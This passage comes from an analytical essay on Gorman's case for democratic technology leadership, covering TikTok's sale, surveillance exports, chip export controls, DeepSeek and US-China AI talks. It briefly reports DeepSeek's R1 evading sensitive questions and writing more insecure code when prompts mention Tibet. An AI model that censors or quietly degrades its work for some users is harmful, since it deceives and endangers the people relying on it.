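The choice of buyers is awkward for Gorman's contrast between democratic and authoritarian technology. The 2024 law applies only to "foreign adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and not to other autocracies. Congress tried to free the app from one authoritarian state, but the sale gave a 15% share to MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, which is also authoritarian. New America's *Trump’s TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* (2026) also warns of a domestic danger, that democratic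 principles can be "traded away under the guise of pragmatism". Gorman got the sale she had asked for, but without the reliable process that was her best answer to the charge of mimicry.

### Privacy law and data brokers

Rules that apply regardless of country have made less progress. A House committee approved a broad privacy bill in 2022 and members introduced another in 2024, but neither reached a vote of the full House. At the end of 2025 the United States still had no general federal privacy law, although about twenty states had passed their own.

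In the package that contained the TikTok law, Congress also barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by foreign adversaries. The ban partly meets Gorman's request from two months earlier, but it does not restrict the domestic trade in such data.

American intelligence agencies also buy commercial data about Americans from brokers, according to a report that the Director of National Intelligence declassified in June 2023. In April 2024 the House voted to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Gorman's proposed limits on sales without consent might reduce these purchases, but her proposal to make brokers disclose foreign ties would not.

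### Does the important line run between regimes?

In September 2025, journalists and rights groups published strong evidence for Gorman's second premise, that the important distinction is between regimes. Their findings came from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of China's Great Firewall. The research group InterSecLab found that Geedge had supplied systems for monitoring and blocking internet traffic to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, none of which is a liberal democracy. The leak is much better evidence than the Bahia video because it consists of the company's internal records.

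The investigation also found technology from companies in democracies. Amnesty International found that Pakistan's national firewall first used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and that the later Geedge version included components from American and French suppliers.

Surveillance is common in democracies too. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries with Chinese AI surveillance technology, a figure Gorman also uses, and 32 with American technology. He found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more cameras, and these percentages don't measure abuse, but they do show that a country's type of government doesn't reliably predict whether it has the technology.

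Two of Gorman's own examples concern decisions made by American companies, although the pressure came from China, as her premise would predict. In June 2020 the videoconferencing company Zoom, citing Chinese law, closed the account of an activist in California over an online memorial for Tiananmen Square. In 2023 Gorman criticised the image generator Midjourney for blocking pictures of Xi Jinping while allowing satire of other leaders.

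A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, is harder to reconcile with the premise. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in October, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

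Courts have split over the government's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

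The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument resembles Gorman's 2020 warning about remote changes to Huawei's software, although she feared that Huawei would do what its government wanted, while the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might not. A democratic government did decline Anthropic's request to rule out mass surveillance, though this does not prove that the Pentagon planned it.

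Gorman's writings suggest the reply that Anthropic could refuse, sue its own government and win in one court, whereas she considers it "fanciful" that a Chinese company could meaningfully refuse the party. She conceded in 2024 that democratic governance is imperfect, which allows for such failures, and she could condemn them on the basis of her argument against authoritarian mimicry.

This reply is persuasive about China, but it weakens the premise. Democracies need a rule against copying authoritarian practices only because they can adopt those practices and remain democracies. It is therefore more useful to ask of any system whether courts, legislators and the public can find out how officials and companies use the data, and stop them. In nearly every case Gorman describes in China, they cannot. They can in some cases in the United States, but government agencies' purchases from data brokers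 show how much US law still allows.

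## Artificial intelligence: regulation, chips and the race with China

In June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Gorman compared the rules that the European Union, the United States and China were drawing up for AI. She had led US work on AI in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, so she knew the American and European approaches firsthand.

The EU's AI Act, then still a bill, sorts systems into four tiers of risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Makers of high-risk systems, including some for policing, schools and medical devices, must assess them before putting them on sale. Chatbots are subject only to transparency rules, and the law does not restrict most other software. American officials had described similar risks in a framework from the national standards agency and in a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", but companies did not have to follow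 either.

China's draft rules of April 2023 would also bind companies. They required generative AI to "reflect socialist core values", made providers responsible for whatever their systems produced and obliged them to apply for a security assessment. Gorman thought the party mainly feared text and images that might spread liberal ideas or undermine its leaders. Europe was closer to China than to the United States in how firmly its rules bound companies, so her contrast between democratic and authoritarian regulation depends on what the rules are for.

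Gorman cited Midjourney's block on images of Xi Jinping as her example of an American company giving way to Chinese censorship. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had said that he wanted to "minimize drama" and that letting people in China use the technology mattered more than letting others produce satire. Neither the European tiers nor the American guidelines she described would have prevented the block. Gorman asked that democracies address such questions of free expression in their talks on AI.

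All three regimes have changed since. The AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. China's final rules kept the clause on socialist values but exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

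Gorman had hoped that Washington and Brussels would present other countries with "a distinct, high-standards democratic offer" on AI regulation. Instead, their approaches have diverged, while China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### Controlling capabilities as well as goods

Regulation was the smaller part of Gorman's AI policy. In January 2024 she told senators that the United States needed a doctrine of "techno-economic statecraft", meaning the coordinated use of export controls, investment screening, sanctions and similar tools. She argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Gorman, 2024) that the existing tools dated from an era when the main worry was weapons of mass destruction. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium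 is, and above a certain level it is weapons material. She gave three reasons why this approach fails for AI.

AI has no clear threshold between civilian and military use. The computing capacity that runs a language model can also run drone swarms or the surveillance of a whole society, and Gorman compared the problem to deciding which internal combustion engines are military. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which its armed forces and civilian industry share talent, research and infrastructure, so a civilian buyer's assurances offer little protection. Gorman also feared non-military harms, including human rights abuses, authoritarian values built into technology, and dependence on Chinese supply chains.

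She concluded that the United States and its allies had to "control capabilities, not only technologies". Controlling a capability means restricting a particular chip and everything else that would let the buyer do the same work, including chipmaking machines, the engineers who service them and rented computing time. She wrote that outpacing China now meant "impeding its capabilities" in selected technologies as well as advancing faster.

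If nobody can separate civilian from military AI, Gorman's first reason would justify withholding almost any advanced computing, which is more than she wants. Only the word "selected" limits her proposal, and she gave no rule for selecting. She did propose a national analysis centre that would study China's options and rehearse economic conflicts much as the Pentagon rehearses wars, which would at least give officials better grounds for choosing. Her argument about military-civil fusion also needs care, because she told the same senators that the Pentagon was learning to draw more effectively on private innovation. The difference between the Chinese and American approaches is whether a company can refuse, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

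Gorman divided AI into three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. She called computing hardware the most straightforward to control. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, with machines from even fewer, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. The American controls of October 2022 therefore restricted the chips, the tools for making them and the work of Americans in China's chip industry. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls. Germany, whose companies supply lasers and optics to the Dutch machine maker ASML, had not.

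She warned that smuggling networks could weaken the controls and that Chinese developers could rent equivalent computing power from cloud companies, which she called "one glaring loophole". To catch smugglers, she wanted a bigger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, along with chips that report their location and software for tracing shell companies. She cited the Chinese genetics company BGI as a cautionary example. Washington had put several of its affiliates on a trade blacklist, but BGI had more than 200 subsidiaries and most of them were not on it.

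### What happened to the two gaps

The warning about smuggling has proved correct. On 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that seventeen people had been charged in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In March, The Washington Times (2026) described an indictment involving servers that contained some of the most advanced chips made by Nvidia, the dominant American supplier.

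The statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Department of Justice then took over a criminal investigation, and its statement mentions no charges against Megaspeed. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, alleges that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

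The cloud computing gap stayed open for almost three years after Gorman's testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the measure the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

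Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of a similar rating to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that operate as a linked system, but a Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

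The rule is close to what Gorman meant by controlling a capability, because it covers the use of a chip that never enters China. But it departs from her argument by exempting commercial recommender systems, including those of social media companies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said "do not pose the same national security threat". A recommender system owned by a Chinese company is what worried her about TikTok. The rule also makes the controls even more dependent on hardware by formally abolishing an unenforced Biden-era regulation that would have controlled some AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

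The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Gorman had warned senators that the United States risked "shooting itself in the foot" by imposing controls on its own, because foreign competitors would fill the orders. The licence requirement also hurts the United States politically, because Indonesia and Brazil are both digital swing states.

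Both gaps she identified were ways around the controls, and she did not discuss whether Washington might loosen them itself. In January 2026 it began allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, after lobbying by Huang, according to The Washington Times. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must screen remote users. In May, Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese companies had been buying still better chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department replied that such purchases had required licences since 2023. The episode resembles her BGI example, but involves computing power rather than genetic data.

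### The DeepSeek debate

Gorman defended chip controls in the Open to Debate event *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, held before an audience at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in May 2025. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued on her side. Their opponents were Susan Thornton, a former senior State Department official for East Asia, and Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group.

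DeepSeek had startled investors that January with a model that came close to the best American ones, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Gorman took the opposite view, noting that DeepSeek's chief executive had admitted the chip bans were a key barrier to the company's growth. She also used DeepSeek as an example of authoritarian AI, saying that its model deflects questions about Xi Jinping or Tiananmen Square by changing the subject. She did not want an autocracy to "build and define the most consequential technologies of our era".

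Thornton warned that American companies would give up a third of the technology market and that allies who did not regard China as an enemy would resent the pressure to join in. She also feared that the controls would raise tensions over Taiwan, where the most important chipmakers are. Triolo said that China was already close behind and that constantly shifting rules disrupted supply chains. His most serious objection was that the controls had so far "precluded" any real collaboration on AI safety between the two countries, just as both approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

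DeepSeek is ambiguous evidence for either side. The company trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls and Washington banned a year later. Its success is therefore little evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would do under controls that also covered such chips. The chief executive's complaint is better evidence for Gorman, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of an American policy. But it shows only that the controls hurt, and the motion was about whether they would keep the United States ahead.

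### Would a democratic lead make people freer?

Hurd gave the plainest version of the premise that a democratic lead produces freer outcomes. He said America might not get AGI right, but he knew "for a fact the Chinese government won't". He also said AGI would be hard for a human to control. This undercuts his first remark, because a country's values can shape the outcome only if somebody in that country can control the system.

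The premise came up again on 28 July 2026 in *The Global AI Race*, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026) discussion between Gorman and Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology strategist at the Asia Society. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, moderated. Gorman had left GMF Technology by then; the Council's biography calls her a former managing director. In its announcement, the Council asked whether there was room for cooperation on the most dangerous uses of AI or whether the rivalry was "purely zero-sum". The Council offers the discussion as a video without a transcript, so Graylin's position is easier to document from other sources.

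In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismisses as "complete BS" the argument that China will not slow down if America does, so America must run as fast as possible to keep authoritarian AI from winning. He and Triolo had argued for cooperation in a January 2025 MIT Technology Review article, *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. They wrote that the race makes both countries less safe, and that both have an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from malicious groups. Gorman can answer the claim that nobody can win, because she cares about who sets the rules in third countries as well as who builds the best model first. Her framing deals less with dangers that would harm both countries equally.

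Another criticism is that talk of a race serves the interests of some who promote it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some proponents believe the story, but says that others want government contracts, investment returns or looser regulation. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, for example, OpenAI asked for protection from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, and presented both as ways for AI built on democratic principles to prevail over the Communist Party's. The criticism does not fit Gorman, who wanted closer alignment with European regulation and a federal privacy law, but others can easily use her language without adopting her policies.

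The United States has a small lead over China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index of general capability, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. In January the group had estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag equals about eight points. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers, partly because of constraints on their industry, are also competing on other kinds of progress, which a single index may miss.

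The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, come from China. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by 3 December it led all open-weight models on one independent index, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka noted. People abroad can run it on rented machines without Moonshot seeing their questions, and the company couldn't take those copies back even if a government ordered it to. The strongest American models run on their makers' servers, where the companies can read users' questions, refuse to answer them or cut off access. If freedom means privacy and control over the systems people use, companies in authoritarian China are offering more of it than American ones.

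DeepSeek's models offer less open information, and some of the censorship is inside the models themselves. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided politically sensitive questions even when they ran it on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The agency has an interest in the answer, but its finding agrees with the academic work. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, and 27% when the prompt said the customer's industrial control system was in Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to treat such subjects as dangerous.

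Open weights also let outside engineers correct a model's distortions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on some 300 topics that Chinese censors restrict, and released the result for free. Still, most people will use the original, and engineers can remove only the distortions they have found. Gorman's Tiananmen example is therefore a good reason to distrust Chinese models as sources on politics and history, but a weaker reason to think that access to them makes people less free.

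A lead also does little for people inside China, because the Communist Party's rules apply to any AI service there, whoever is ahead. Midjourney's choice suggests that a leading American company may adapt to those rules rather than loosen them. The premise is most convincing for third countries choosing a supplier, but even there it depends on American companies offering products that buyers can inspect, afford and keep.

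### Catastrophic risk and cooperation with Beijing

Gorman hardly discussed catastrophic risk from AI in her testimony. In 2023 she mentioned "the threat of AI-driven extinction" once, in a list of concerns that were getting attention while free expression was not. The dangers she described to the Senate in 2024 come from states misusing AI, such as for drone swarms or surveillance, not from systems escaping human control. She neither proposed nor rejected cooperation with China on AI safety in either testimony. She supported joint work with Europe on measuring AI risks and evaluating whether systems are trustworthy.

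The two governments have since gone further than Triolo expected. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing, they agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). PBS News' *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance* (2026) reported in September that the two leaders would discuss AI again. Export controls evidently do not rule out talks, since they were in force throughout, although the agreement followed the decision to allow H200 sales.

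The Carnegie Endowment essay recommends modest goals and an approach it calls "AI safety in parallel". Such an approach would fit Gorman's framing more easily than joint research, because two rivals can each test their own models for the same dangers without sharing chips or weights, or having to trust each other's courts.
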